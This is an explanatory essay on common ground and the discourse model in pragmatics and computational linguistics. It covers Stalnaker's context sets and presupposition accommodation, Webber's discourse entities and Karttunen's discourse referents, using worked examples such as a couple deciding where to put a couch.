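# Common ground and the discourse model: how shared beliefs and intentions accumulate in dialogue

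## What are the common ground and the discourse model?

Common ground is the information that the people in a conversation take themselves to share. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists use the idea to explain, among other things, why a remark that makes sense between two friends can confuse a stranger who knows the language just as well.

For information to be common ground, people must not only have it but also recognize that the others have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither can tell that the other knows. If Fred asked Barney, "Shall we take Betty to lunch tomorrow?", the question would puzzle Barney, at least for a moment, so a careful Fred would first find out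 whether Barney had heard the news. If Betty instead addresses one email to both men, each can see that the other knows, and Fred can simply ask about lunch. Only the joint message puts Betty's visit into the common ground. In the entry's other example, a pink marble in someone's pocket is present during every conversation its owner has, but it becomes common ground only when the owner shows it or mentions it.

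People usually share some common ground before they start talking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes personal common ground, which people build up by doing and discussing things together, from communal common ground, which they have because they belong to the same community. Two paediatricians who have never met can assume a lot of shared medical knowledge once each knows the other's profession. A visitor to London who asks a passer-by "Are you from around here?" before asking the way to the British Museum is checking for communal common ground.

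### Beliefs, intentions and plans

A proposition is the content of a statement, and it can be true or false. "The couch is green" and its French translation are different sentences that express the same proposition. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. An intention is a different kind of state. Someone who intends to move the couch has settled on moving it. The belief that the couch is green is mistaken if the couch is blue, but if nobody ever moves the couch, the intention to move it is unfulfilled rather than mistaken in that way.

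A plan consists of a goal and a person's intentions for achieving it. Planning researchers distinguish plans from recipes, which are a person's knowledge of what actions achieve a goal and under what conditions. For example, someone can know how to make an omelette without planning to make one.

In *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue*, a computational study from the mid-1990s, Walker describes dialogue as a process in which the participants add to what they already assume they mutually believe or intend. A belief is mutual, roughly, when all the participants hold it, all believe that all hold it, and so on.

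### Ann and Ben furnish a flat

Marilyn Walker tried the idea out on two simulated agents who had to agree on furniture for a two-room house. For a similar human example, suppose Ann and Ben have rented a flat with a study and a bedroom and are deciding what goes where. Before they speak, it is already common ground that they both speak English, that the flat has two rooms, that they own a couch, a desk and a lamp, and that they want to decide today.

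Ann says, "The couch fits through the door." She has measured it, and Ben has no reason to doubt her, so the proposition joins the common ground. Either of them can then rely on it without repeating it. According to Stalnaker's *Presuppositions* (1973), a speaker who asserts something may reasonably take it for granted until somebody denies, challenges, retracts or forgets it. Propositions can therefore leave the common ground, as Ann's does if Ben measures the door and finds it two centimetres too narrow.

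Next Ann says, "Let's put it in the study." This is a proposal rather than a claim, so Ben can't sensibly reply "That's false." In Walker's model, the content of a proposal is only an option until both parties accept it, and then it becomes an intention. If Ben says "Fine", they both now intend to put the couch in the study, and they have one step of a plan. If he instead moves on to the desk without objecting, in Walker's model Ann can infer by default that he has accepted.

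Suppose instead that Ben says no. The intention is not added, but the common ground still grows, because both of them now know that Ann suggested the study and that Ben turned it down. Stalnaker (2002) points out in *Common Ground* that even the most closed-minded listener, whom no argument will move, comes to believe that something has been said.

Ben also has to work out what "it" refers to in Ann's proposal. He can do so because she introduced a particular couch in her previous sentence. If Ann had opened with "Let's put it in the study", Ben would have had to ask "Put what?", even though he knew they owned a couch. So besides their shared knowledge of the couch, Ben needs a record of what they have been talking about, with an item in it for the couch. Linguists call this item a discourse entity, and the structured record that contains it a discourse model.

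### Where the terms come from

The idea is older than the terms "common ground" and "discourse model". Bart Geurts (2024), in *Notes to Common Ground in Pragmatics*, quotes an early twentieth-century manuscript in which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce considers what two people would both take for granted if they met in person. Peirce adds that each would know that the other knew it, and would know that the other knew that, without end.

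The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the phrase "common ground" to the study of conversation in his William James Lectures, which he gave at Harvard in early 1967. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, the lectures circulated widely as an unauthorised manuscript before they appeared in *Studies in the Way of Words*. Stalnaker, who traces the phrase to Grice, found no definition of it in the published lectures, only a few remarks about propositions that have "common ground status".

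The philosopher Robert Stalnaker turned the phrase "common ground" into a theory during the 1970s to solve a problem about presupposition. Someone who says "Sam does not regret voting for Nader" takes it for granted that Sam voted for Nader. On the standard account, presupposition was a relation between sentences, and one sentence presupposed another if the second had to be true for the first to be either true or false. Stalnaker argued in a 1973 paper that it is speakers who presuppose things, often without noticing. In his example, someone asks him who will win the next presidential election, and he answers "George McGovern". Neither has mentioned that Richard Nixon is running, yet both presuppose it. One can tell from what they would be prepared to say next. If one of them said "McGovern is going to win, so Nixon will lose", the other would not ask for the missing premise.

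In his 1978 paper "Assertion", Stalnaker treated what a speaker presupposes as what that speaker takes to be common ground. He drew on David Lewis's account of common knowledge, which Lewis had developed from Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate their choices without communicating. Stalnaker also represented the common ground by the context set, which is the set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, in which everything in the common ground is true. The term "common ground" was slow to become standard. In 1992 the psychologist Herbert Clark listed nine other terms in use for roughly the same thing, including "shared knowledge" and "mutual beliefs".

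The term "discourse model" has a more practical origin. Bonnie Webber, a computer scientist, wanted people to be able to type to a machine in ordinary English, with all its pronouns and omissions, because spelling everything out would be slow and tiresome. Webber (1978), in *A Formal Approach to Discourse Anaphora*, complained that earlier research had looked almost entirely at how a listener chooses among the things a pronoun might refer to, and had not properly asked how those candidates became available.

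Webber argued that explaining pronouns requires going beyond the language itself to a model of the situation, which each participant builds from the conversation. *Description Formation and Discourse Model Synthesis*, a shorter paper of hers from the same period, describes this model as a structured collection of entities, organised by their roles and relations. The speaker has a model of some situation and tries to get the listener to build a similar one. Entities can be sets, events, facts and hypotheses as well as physical objects, which is why Ben could answer Ann's proposal with "It would block the window" and mean by "it" the act of putting the couch there. The main technical part of Webber's work is the rules by which particular phrases create particular entities. By the time of *Deictic Reference and Discourse Structure* (Webber, 1989), she could say it was widely believed that people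 understand a discourse by building a partial mental model of the situation.

### One stock or several?

Walker uses "discourse model" and "common ground" as two names for the set of assumed mutual beliefs and intentions, citing Webber and Stalnaker. Combining them this way is sensible for a researcher building agents that plan by talking, but neither Webber nor Stalnaker defined their notion that way. The definition that includes intentions is Walker's own.

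Stalnaker's common ground holds propositions, which in the 2002 version are those the parties treat as true for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they believe them. (Ben may think the smaller room is really a cupboard and still go along with calling it the study.) Intentions can be included as propositions, such as "Ann and Ben intend to put the couch in the study", but this may not be enough. Geurts asks what happens when Barney promises Betty to mow the lawn. If the promise only adds the proposition that Barney will mow the lawn, it does the same thing as a prediction. One can reply that the promise instead adds the proposition that Barney has committed himself to mowing. That seems right, but it relies on an account of commitment, which the stock of propositions does not provide. Walker's agents avoid the difficulty by keeping beliefs and intentions in separate databases.

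Another weakness of a bare set of propositions, which Geurts also points out, is that it doesn't distinguish between Betty's two stories. The proposition that she will be in town tomorrow is the same whether Fred and Barney learned it separately or together. Whether it is common ground depends on how the two men relate to it and to each other, and the set doesn't include that information.

Webber's discourse model is further from Walker's definition than Stalnaker's common ground is. It is a collection of entities, though their descriptions carry information too. Combining entities and intentions in one record was difficult. Massimo Poesio and David Traum faced this problem in *Conversational Actions and Discourse Situations*, where they needed a model of context for a computer assistant that would plan rail freight in conversation with its user. The assistant had to follow pronouns. "There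 is an engine at Avon" makes the engine available, so the user can then say "It is hooked to a boxcar". The assistant also had to work out what the user was trying to do. Theories of reference and theories of intention had each produced detailed accounts of context, but the two did not fit together. Poesio and Traum judged that existing theories of the common ground differed in almost all essential details. They entered the utterances themselves in the common ground, as actions that both parties had witnessed, and attached both kinds of information to them.

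Common ground belongs to a group, but a discourse model, for Webber, belongs to one person, so a conversation between two people involves two models. A pronoun refers to an entity in the speaker's model, and the speaker presumes that the listener's model has a counterpart. Stalnaker similarly separates the common ground from each speaker's beliefs about it, which can be wrong. Walker's phrase "assumed mutual beliefs" doesn't specify who does the assuming, but in her simulations each agent has its own store of beliefs, some of which it takes to be mutual, and there is no single shared set. It seems clearer to keep both terms, with "common ground" for what the parties take themselves to share and "discourse model" for one participant's own record of the things under discussion.

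The distinction matters when the two people's records differ. Suppose Ann and Ben own two couches, a green one in storage and a purple one at his mother's house. Ann measures the green one and announces that the couch fits through the door. Ben, who has forgotten about the storage unit, thinks of the purple one. "Let's put it in the study", says Ann, and Ben agrees. Each of them has an entity for "it", and each is sure that they have settled something. But it isn't common ground which couch they are discussing, because both of them would have to take it to be the same one. Neither has any reason to suspect a problem until one of them mentions the colour or the movers arrive.

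## How does an assertion change the common ground?

Forget the second couch, and suppose that Ann and Ben have bought a single couch, which is still in the shop. They don't yet know whether it fits through the door, whether the shop delivers on Friday, or whether the lift in their building works. Each question has two possible answers, so their common ground leaves open 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways things might be. Those eight possible worlds are their context set. (Strictly speaking there are countless worlds, since the common ground also leaves open how many ducks there are in the park, but worlds that differ only in ducks can count as one here.)

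Stalnaker also treats a proposition as a set of worlds, those in which it is true. When Ann says "The couch fits through the door", her proposition contains four of the eight worlds in the context set. If Ben doesn't object, the other four drop out. Ann then adds, "If it fits, the shop delivers on Friday." That removes the worlds in which the couch fits but the shop doesn't deliver on Friday, leaving two.

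| World | Couch fits | Friday delivery | Lift works | After "The couch fits" | After "If it fits, the shop delivers on Friday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | in | in |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | in | in |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | in | out |
| 4 | yes | no | no | in | out |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | out | out |
| 6 | no | yes | no | out | out |
| 7 | no | no | yes | out | out |
| 8 | no | no | no | out | out |

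Worlds 1 and 2 differ only in the lift. The shop delivers on Friday in both, so Friday delivery is now common ground, although nobody has asserted it. This depends on Stalnaker's acknowledged idealisation that the people in his model believe everything that follows from their beliefs. If Ben were tired, he might not combine Ann's two remarks to infer that the shop delivers on Friday.

In general, if c is the context set before an assertion and p is the set of worlds in which the asserted proposition is true, an accepted assertion leaves c ∩ p, the worlds that belong to both. Stephenson (2009) points out in *Conversation and Common Ground* that adding p to the common ground, intersecting p with the context set, and removing the worlds where p is false are equivalent. The order of the assertions makes no difference to the result. If Ann had asserted her conditional first, it would have left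 six worlds, and "The couch fits" would then have reduced them to the same two.

The table uses a weak meaning of "if", under which Ann's sentence excludes only the worlds where the couch fits and no delivery comes. Linguists disagree about whether this meaning is strong enough, and Stalnaker's own *Indicative Conditionals* (1975) gives "if" a stronger one. Both meanings exclude the same worlds here, because the couch already fits in every remaining world when Ann says "if".

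### Proposals and objections

The context set shrinks only if Ben doesn't object. Sider, in *Stalnaker on Assertion*, quotes the 1978 definition, which says that an assertion shrinks the context set "provided that there are no objections from the other participants in the conversation". Yablo (2011), in *Assertion*, therefore describes an assertion as a proposal to replace the old context set with a smaller one. Ben can reject the proposal by saying "No it doesn't" or "How do you know?", and his silence usually counts as acceptance. A speaker may even expect the proposal to be rejected. Stalnaker compared this to a poker player who places a bet knowing that everyone else will fold, and Stephenson adds the example of a person who complains of looking fat in a pair of trousers and hopes that somebody will disagree.

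If Ben rejects Ann's claim, it still becomes common ground that she made it, as with her rejected proposal about the study. If he thinks she is sincere, it also becomes common ground that she believes it. So an assertion that succeeds changes the context set twice, once when everybody notices that Ann has spoken and again when Ben goes along with what she said. Stalnaker explains the first change with an example that involves no speech. Two Californians are in a room when the lights go out. It is immediately common ground between them that the lights are out. If they already took it for granted that the clocks stop when the lights go out, it is also common ground that the clocks have stopped. An utterance changes the common ground in the same way, which matters a great deal for presupposition.

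### Principles for a proper assertion

The 1978 paper sets out three principles that an assertion should satisfy, which Yablo names. The first, non-triviality, is that the asserted proposition is true in some worlds of the context set and false in others. If it is true in all of them, the assertion removes no worlds. If it is false in all of them, accepting it would remove every world and make the common ground contradictory.

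Evaluability means that the proposition is either true or false in every world of the context set. Ben arguably breaches this if he says "My brother's van is big enough" while it is still open whether his brother has a van. Unequivocality means that the words express the same proposition in every world of the context set, so a hearer can know what was said without first settling an open fact. Stalnaker's *Assertion Revisited* illustrates a breach of unequivocality with a policeman who has stopped a driver whose licence requires glasses. "I've got contacts," says the driver, and the policeman replies that he doesn't care who the driver knows. The driver's words express a different proposition in the real world than in the worlds that the policeman thinks they might be in.

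The principles do most of their work when somebody seems to break one. According to Yablo, a hearer can conclude that the speaker's context set was not what it seemed, that the speaker didn't say what they seemed to say, or that the speaker really did break the rule. Stalnaker expected real breaches to be unusual, because both the context and the interpretation have a lot of give in them. If Ben announces that the couch fits just after Ann has told him so, she will probably guess that he didn't hear her, and that his context set still had all eight worlds in it. (People also repeat themselves quite knowingly, so either non-triviality is too strict or a repetition does some job other than adding its content.)

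Reinterpreting the words is easier to follow with an example from Stalnaker and a small table. Two people hear a woman's voice in the next room, and one of them says, "That is either Zsa Zsa Gabor or Elizabeth Anscombe." Gabor was a film star and Anscombe a philosopher. Suppose the only other person it could be is Tricia Nixon, the president's daughter. On the theory of "that" which Stalnaker took over from other philosophers, the word picks out whoever is next door, so what the sentence expresses depends on who that is. In the table, each row fixes who is next door when the speaker talks, and each column is a world in which to evaluate the resulting proposition.

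| Person "that" picks out | True in the Gabor world? | True in the Anscombe world? | True in the Nixon world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor | true | true | true |
| Anscombe | true | true | true |
| Nixon | false | false | false |

Suppose someone hears a woman next door and says, "That is either Gabor or Anscombe." If it is Gabor or Anscombe, the speaker has said something that couldn't be false, so it excludes nothing. If it is Nixon, the speaker has said something that couldn't be true. The remark breaches non-triviality, because nothing it could express is informative, and unequivocality, because what it expresses depends on who is next door. But the hearer does learn that it isn't Nixon. Stalnaker explains this with the diagonal, which takes what the words would express in each world and checks whether that is true in the same world. The result is true in the Gabor and Anscombe worlds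 and false in the Nixon world, so the Nixon world is excluded. He applies the same method to "Hesperus is Phosphorus", which uses two names for Venus and so seems to state a necessary truth, yet can tell somebody something about the sky.

These cases show that the context set has to cover facts about the conversation as well as its subject matter. *Context* (2014) extends the point with an example that Stalnaker took from Mark Richard and that the linguist Craige Roberts retells in her review of the book. A woman in a phone booth is talking to a man on the phone. She can also see a man waving at her, but doesn't realise that he is the man she is talking to. She tells the man on the phone that the man waving at her thinks she is in danger, and adds that he, the person she is talking to, doesn't think so. Both statements seem true, though they are about the same person. Stalnaker's explanation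 is that a common ground also includes the ways in which people identify each other. In every world that the two of them leave open, the man on the phone and the man waving are different people. Roberts thinks the basic insight is correct but that details are missing, such as how a hearer can tell which way of identifying someone is being used.

### Presuppositions that are news to the hearer

Speakers often presuppose things their hearers have never heard of, which they shouldn't do if they presuppose only what they take to be common ground. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she will miss a meeting and explains, "I have to pick up my sister at the airport." Bob didn't know that she had a sister, but he isn't confused. If the sentence is appropriate only when the speaker takes it to be common ground that she has a sister, Stalnaker explains the exchange roughly as follows.

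1. Alice speaks, and it is common ground that she has spoken.
2. Both of them already take it for granted that they know English and use it appropriately. So it becomes common ground that Alice takes her having a sister to be common ground.
3. Bob assumes that Alice knows whether she has a sister, and so he comes to believe that she has one.
4. Since Bob believes it, and it is common ground that Alice takes it to be common ground, it actually is common ground.
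5. Bob accepts or rejects what Alice asserted, which is that she can't come because she has to go to the airport.

Alice's presupposition would have been false just before she spoke, but Stalnaker thinks it only has to be true after she speaks and before the hearer accepts or rejects what she said. By then it is true, partly because she made it. Bob's possible replies support this ordering. If he says that the sister could take a bus, he rejects Alice's reason but leaves the sister in the common ground. To question whether Alice has a sister, he would have to interrupt in some other way. Stephenson gives an example of such an interruption, in reply to a speaker who mentions a brother, that begins "Hey, wait a minute!"

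David Lewis named this process accommodation in 1979 and stated it as a rule. If someone says something that requires a presupposition, and that presupposition is missing, then within certain limits it comes into existence at that moment. Stalnaker derives the same result without a special rule, from the way people ordinarily change their beliefs when something happens in front of them.

Critics object that accommodation makes the presupposition requirement empty, because if a missing presupposition appears whenever a speaker needs it, no sentence is ever inappropriate for lack of one. The linguist Gerald Gazdar complained in 1979 that accommodation makes most ordinary conversation a special case and protects the theory from any counterexample. Von Fintel (2000) reports the philosopher Christopher Gauker's argument that informative presuppositions are incompatible with the common-ground view.

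Stalnaker replies in part that it is normal to rely on information that comes from the speech act itself. When Alice points at a woman and says "She is the senior senator from California", her own gesture makes clear whom she means. He also says that his aim was to describe what speakers tend to take for granted and then explain it, case by case if necessary, and never to define a relation between sentences.

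His examples of accommodation failing seem a better answer to Gazdar. One, from Saul Kripke, is "Tonight Sam is having dinner in New York too." Everybody knows that other people will be having dinner in New York, so that presupposition is already met, but the sentence is still odd if nobody has mentioned another diner. "Too" has to refer to a particular person, and the hearer can't add that person to the common ground without knowing who it is. In another, from von Fintel, a daughter tells her father she forgot to mention that "my fiancé and I are moving to Seattle next week." Her father can work out that she is engaged, but he would probably like to discuss it, and she has treated it as something he already knew. So accommodation works only when the hearer can tell what the missing information is, has no reason to doubt it, and doesn't mind getting it in passing.

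Some linguists accept the explanation but reject the theory it was meant to save. Simons (2003), in *Presupposition and Accommodation*, argues that, given Stalnaker's own views, the presuppositional requirements of utterances do not drive accommodation. *Presupposition without common ground* goes further, concluding that treating presuppositions as constraints on the common ground is inconsistent with explaining them by conversational inference. By contrast, *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* (2011) defends accommodation as necessary and unmysterious.

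In *Enlightened Update*, Thomason, Stone and DeVault drop the requirement that a presupposition be common ground. They treat it as a commitment that the speaker may hold privately, as long as the hearer can recognise it from the utterance and the information the two share. When somebody says "I have to pick up my cat at the veterinarian", the hearer looks for the best explanation of the remark, which includes the speaker having a cat. They built a simple conversational agent that reasons this way, giving each assumption a penalty and searching for the explanation with the lowest total penalty. Their account and Stalnaker's predict the same outcome in Alice's case, but theirs is arguably simpler because it doesn't have to specify exactly when the sister became common ground.

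### Treating as true and believing

Ann and Ben needn't believe everything in their common ground. Ben could go along with calling a room the study even if he thinks it's a cupboard. Stalnaker calls this attitude "acceptance", which means ignoring, at least for a while, the possibility that a proposition is false. The simplest reason to accept a proposition is that one believes it, but one can also presume that a defendant is innocent for the sake of fairness, or grant a point for the sake of argument. In Stalnaker's 2002 definition, a proposition is common ground in a group if all the members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on.

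Only the innermost attitude is acceptance, and the others are beliefs, because people can talk on the basis of something they know to be false, but only if each really knows that the others are doing so too. Stalnaker points out that even a liar has to believe the hearer will have the information needed to interpret the lie.

Suppose Alice says at a party, "The man drinking a martini is a philosopher", and Bob knows that the man's glass contains Perrier. Stalnaker calls a context like this defective, meaning that the participants differ in what they take to be common ground. Bob could correct her, as he would if she looked at his baby daughter and asked "How old is he?" But the man's drink doesn't matter here, so Bob may treat it as a martini, though he knows it isn't, and still learn that the man is a philosopher. The exchange would work equally well if Alice also knew about the Perrier,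 or even if each of them knew that the other knew.

In *Context*, Stalnaker describes belief as the default for acceptance, but he also allows that people may mutually believe something that isn't common ground, because one of them isn't prepared to acknowledge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver caught speeding who mentions being in a hurry and asks the officer whether they can "settle this right now". Both understand that the driver is offering a bribe. On Stalnaker's suggestion, the offer is mutually believed but isn't common ground, so the driver can still deny having made it.

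According to the encyclopedia, this contradicts Stalnaker's own definition of common ground as mutual acceptance. Believing something is one way of accepting it, so if the driver and the officer mutually believe that a bribe is on offer, they also mutually accept it, and the offer should be in the common ground.

This is a good objection, but Stalnaker's account seems repairable. The objection assumes that believing something always involves accepting it. That holds on the broad notion of acceptance in his 1984 book *Inquiry*, which counts belief as one kind of acceptance. It need not hold if acceptance means accepting something for the purpose of the conversation. The officer can be quite sure that he has heard a bribe and still carry on as if the driver had asked about paperwork. The Grice Club (2017), a blog, reproduces a discussion of *Context* that reads Stalnaker this way. On this reading,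 mutual acceptance for current purposes is what matters, and actual belief is neither necessary nor sufficient. But Stalnaker uses both notions, since his 2002 paper also lists belief as a kind of acceptance, so he would have to give up the broad one, at least here. It also isn't obvious that the bribe is mutually believed, because such a vague offer may leave the officer wondering whether the driver knows that he understood.

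### Promises, questions and commands

Stalnaker's update covers assertions, but people in conversation also ask questions, give orders and make promises. Geurts objected, using the example of Barney and the lawn, that a set of worlds does not distinguish a promise from a prediction, since both would only remove the worlds in which the grass stays long. The usual response has been to keep the context set and add another component alongside it.

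In the paper that introduced accommodation, Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game, in which the score determines which moves are correct and the moves in turn change the score. The score of a conversation includes what the participants presuppose and how strictly they are using vague words. If Ann says "The study is square", Ben will probably accept it while they are choosing furniture but dispute it when they are laying tiles. Lewis thought that the score tends to shift so as to make what people say acceptable, and he saw the accommodation of presuppositions as one case of this tendency. Roberts reports that Stalnaker finds this picture too rule-governed and would prefer changes in the context to follow from what reasonable people conclude when somebody speaks.

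Questions need a different addition. Stephenson gives the standard view that the meaning of a question is the set of its possible answers. In the flat, the two remaining worlds differ in whether the lift works. When Ben asks "Does the lift work?", he divides the context set into a part for each answer, without removing either world, and invites Ann to choose. Roberts proposes, in a different paper, that a conversation has a stack of questions under discussion. If Ann has asked whether the couch will be upstairs by Friday night, Ben's question about the lift goes on top of hers, and once they have settled it they return to hers. The stack helps explain why "The lift works" is sensible to say at this point and "The desk is made of oak" isn't, even though both would shrink the context set. In her review of *Context*, Roberts complains that Stalnaker discusses neither questions nor commands in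 the book.

The linguists Donka Farkas and Kim Bruce add a "Table" for issues that the participants are still negotiating, along with a separate record of what each speaker has publicly committed to. This fits the idea of an assertion as a proposal, since Ann's claim about the couch stays on the Table until Ben reacts. The formula c ∩ p gives only the context that results if he accepts it.

The linguist Paul Portner introduced a to-do list to account for commands. If Ann tells Ben to measure the desk, the context set keeps the worlds in which he never does, because an order doesn't make it common ground that he will obey. The order adds measuring the desk to Ben's list, and the worlds in which he measures it now rank above the others. One could treat promises similarly. Barney's promise to mow would put mowing on his own list, while a prediction that he will mow would only remove worlds from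 the context set.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the to-do list and the stack of questions ad hoc, on the grounds that neither makes essential use of Stalnaker's framework. That seems a little harsh, since a question divides the same set of worlds that an assertion shrinks, and a to-do list can rank those worlds. But nobody would have predicted a list or a stack from the idea of common ground alone, and linguists added them because people give orders and ask questions.

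Whether these models represent intentions depends on how much an intention has to include. In *Précis of Context*, Stalnaker (2016) requires the common ground to include information about the participants' beliefs and intentions, but represents this information as propositions. A to-do list comes closer to the intention itself, but Ann can put a job on Ben's list that he has no intention of doing. Even if he agrees to do it, the list doesn't record what the job is for. Suppose he has agreed to call his brother for help carrying the couch on Friday, and then the couch turns out not to fit. Ben should no longer make the call, but the list doesn't connect the call with the couch.

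Lewis did include plans in the conversational score. He imagined people plotting a theft, one of whom says, "Then you drive the getaway car up to the side gate." If the plan didn't already include a getaway car, accommodation adds one. Ann and Ben could do the same with "Then we'll put the lamp on the desk", which would settle that the lamp and the desk are going in the same room. But Lewis didn't say what a plan consists of. Thomason and colleagues draw on work on planning in philosophy and artificial intelligence to describe the structure of an intention. On their account, it includes the circumstances the agent is counting on, the actions, and the reason those actions should bring about what the agent wants in those circumstances. They apply this account to the intention behind an utterance. If Ben's intention to ring his brother had the same structure, it would include the condition that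 the couch fits, and he would know to drop the intention if it didn't.

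## How does a listener build a model of what is being talked about?

When Ann says "Let's put it in the study", Ben can know everything in the common ground and still not know what "it" refers to. Neither the context set nor a stack of questions nor a to-do list includes this information. In 1978 Webber proposed an account of what other information he needs.

On Webber's account, Ann's "it" refers to the couch in her own model of the situation. She presumes that what she has said so far has given Ben a counterpart in his model, which he can identify from as little as a pronoun. These models hold much less than a person's memory. They only have to support what the two of them have said so far, regardless of whether Ben already knew it or will remember it tomorrow.

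Webber regards discourse entities as basically "hooks for descriptions". A listener who hears that Mary had a little lamb, and then "Its fleece was white as snow", has two candidates for "its". He can choose between them because he has described one as a lamb and the other as someone called Mary. If he knows Mary, he may add that the lamb is Snookums. But if he hears that Bruce, who owns several chairs, has taken a chair to the upholsterer, he may know Bruce's furniture and still can't tell which chair the speaker means. He needs a description that he can build from the conversation alone, which Webber calls an initial description.

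### The yellow T-shirt

Webber's main example is "Wendy bought a yellow T-shirt that Bruce had liked", followed by "It cost twenty dollars." If Bruce had liked three yellow T-shirts and Wendy bought two of them, the first sentence would still be true, but "the yellow T-shirt that Bruce had liked" would fit three shirts, and "the yellow T-shirt that Bruce had liked and that Wendy bought" would fit two. The speaker hasn't ruled this out, so a listener who adopts either description of "it" assumes something that nobody said.

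The speaker mentioned only one shirt, though, so Webber includes the mention in the description. "It" is the yellow T-shirt that Bruce had liked, that Wendy bought and that this sentence evoked. "Evoke" is Webber's word for bringing an entity into the listener's model. The other details are kept so that the listener can work out that Wendy probably owns the shirt now, or that Bruce would be pleased to see it, even though "the T-shirt that this sentence evoked" already fits a single shirt.

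Her rule for simple cases is:

(∃x : C) F(x) ⇒ (∃z) z = ιx [C(x) & F(x) & evoke(S, x)]

Here C is the class the noun phrase picks out (yellow T-shirts that Bruce had liked), F is what the rest of the sentence adds (Wendy bought it), and S is a label for the sentence. The symbol ι means "the unique x such that". If sentence S has the form "some C is F", the listener can add an entity z, which is the C that is F and was evoked by S. A computer could apply the rule to the logical form of a sentence without any information about T-shirts.

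The evoking condition works best when the speaker has a particular shirt in mind. Someone who has only seen a till receipt might know that Wendy bought at least one of the shirts Bruce liked, and say so. If she bought two, nothing determines which one the sentence evoked. Webber could reply that an entity belongs to the model and needn't correspond to any particular shirt, but then it is hard to explain what "the" means in the description.

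Definite phrases are simpler than indefinite ones. If the speaker says "Wendy bought the yellow T-shirt that Bruce had liked", the listener can use the noun phrase itself as the description, without mentioning the sentence or the purchase. In *“the”, “a”, and “”* (the empty quotation marks stand for plurals with no article), Hobbs (2010) explains that a speaker uses "the" to convey that both speaker and listener can identify the thing from the description, and "a" to convey that they can't.

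"The" doesn't always refer back, though, and "a" doesn't always introduce something new. Webber, in *Structure and Ostension in the Interpretation of Discourse Deixis*, gives the example of someone who walks up to a house and notices that "the side door was wide open". Nobody has mentioned a side door, and many houses don't have one, but the listener adds it to the model by accommodation. Fraurud (1990) also questions the decisive role that most accounts give to definiteness.

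Plural phrases follow the same two patterns. After "I saw some guys from Kiss on TV today", "they" refers to the ones the speaker saw and mentioned, and after "I saw the guys from Kiss", it refers to the whole band. After a phrase with "few", "they" can refer to the whole group or only to the members being described. In "Few linguists smoke since they know it causes cancer", "they" refers to linguists in general. But if few linguists were at a party and "they" drank an enormous amount, "they" refers only to the linguists who came.

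### When there is nothing for "it" to refer to

An indefinite phrase doesn't always give the listener an entity. The linguist Lauri Karttunen worked on this problem a decade before Webber and used the term "discourse referent" in *What Do Referential Indices Refer To?* (1968). In *Discourse Referents*, Karttunen imagined a machine that reads a text and keeps a file on every individual the text mentions, which requires it to recognise when to open a new file. On Karttunen's definition, an indefinite phrase establishes a discourse referent if and only if a later pronoun or definite phrase can refer to the same thing.

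| Sentence | Can a later "it" refer back? |
|---|---|
| Bill has a car. | yes |
| Bill doesn't have a car. | no |
| John wants to catch a fish. | no |
| John managed to find an apartment. | yes |
| John didn't manage to find an apartment. | no |
| John didn't fail to find an answer. | yes |
| Bill didn't realize that he had a dime. | yes |

The pattern mostly depends on whether the sentence commits the speaker to the thing's existence. In the answer example, the two negatives cancel out, and "realize" presupposes the dime even after "didn't". The table covers only cases where the speaker has no particular car or fish in mind. "Bill didn't see a misprint" could be about one certain misprint, and then "it" is fine. The thing doesn't actually have to exist, since "Bill saw a unicorn" allows "it" just as "Bill has a car" does.

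Reports of what others believe are harder to model. After reporting Bill's claim that he saw a lion on the street, a speaker can add that, according to Bill, the lion had escaped from the zoo, even if the speaker doesn't believe there was a lion. Karttunen concluded that the machine would have to separate the world as the speaker sees it from the world as Bill sees it, because a referent may exist in one but not the other.

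Webber saw no basic difference between her discourse entities and Karttunen's discourse referents, but she added descriptions, which help with some awkward cases. After "If Wendy has a cat, it is a Burmese", the entity is "the cat that Wendy has, if she has a cat", so the speaker can't continue with "Yesterday it ate a hole in my sweater". In another example, a speaker complains that either Bruce has a new car or he has borrowed his brother's, and that in any case "it is blocking my driveway". Webber prefers to give the listener a single entity, described as Bruce's new car if he has one and his brother's car otherwise. The listener can then reason that it is large and movable without deciding whose it is.

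Negation is more complicated than Karttunen's examples suggest. "Bruce didn't marry a Swedish girl" can continue with "He is just living with her", "She is from Denmark" or "As far as I know, he's still single." Only the first two imply that there is a woman. Webber suggests that a computer should wait to see whether a pronoun follows. If none does, it needn't add anyone to its model. If "she" follows, it can build the usual description, knowing that at least one part must be wrong, and use the new sentence to find out which part, as "She is from Denmark" rules out "Swedish".

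### Every man who owns a donkey

The philosopher Peter Geach made the sentence "Every man who owns a donkey beats it" famous in 1962. Standard logic translates "a donkey" as "there is a donkey such that", but no position for that phrase gives this sentence the right meaning. If the phrase stays inside "who owns a donkey", the later "it" can't refer back to the donkey. If it goes at the front, the sentence is about one particular donkey that all the men own.

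Webber applies the T-shirt rule to the relative clause "who owns a donkey." If some man u owns a donkey, there is an entity describable as "the just-mentioned donkey that u owns." Every man the sentence is about owns a donkey, so u can stand for any of them, and the sentence means "Every man who owns a donkey beats the just-mentioned donkey he owns." Webber calls an entity whose description contains a variable like u a parameterized individual. It is available only within the sentence, so a speaker can't go on to say "It is called Eeyore." But the listener can build a set of donkeys from it, which is why "However, the donkeys are planning to get back at them" makes sense as a next sentence.

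A man who owns two donkeys is a problem for this analysis, because neither animal is "the" donkey he owns. Adding "just-mentioned" doesn't help, because the speaker hasn't mentioned either donkey in particular. Roberts makes a related objection to theories that treat some pronouns as disguised definite descriptions, arguing that the uniqueness such descriptions imply is too strong for pronouns.

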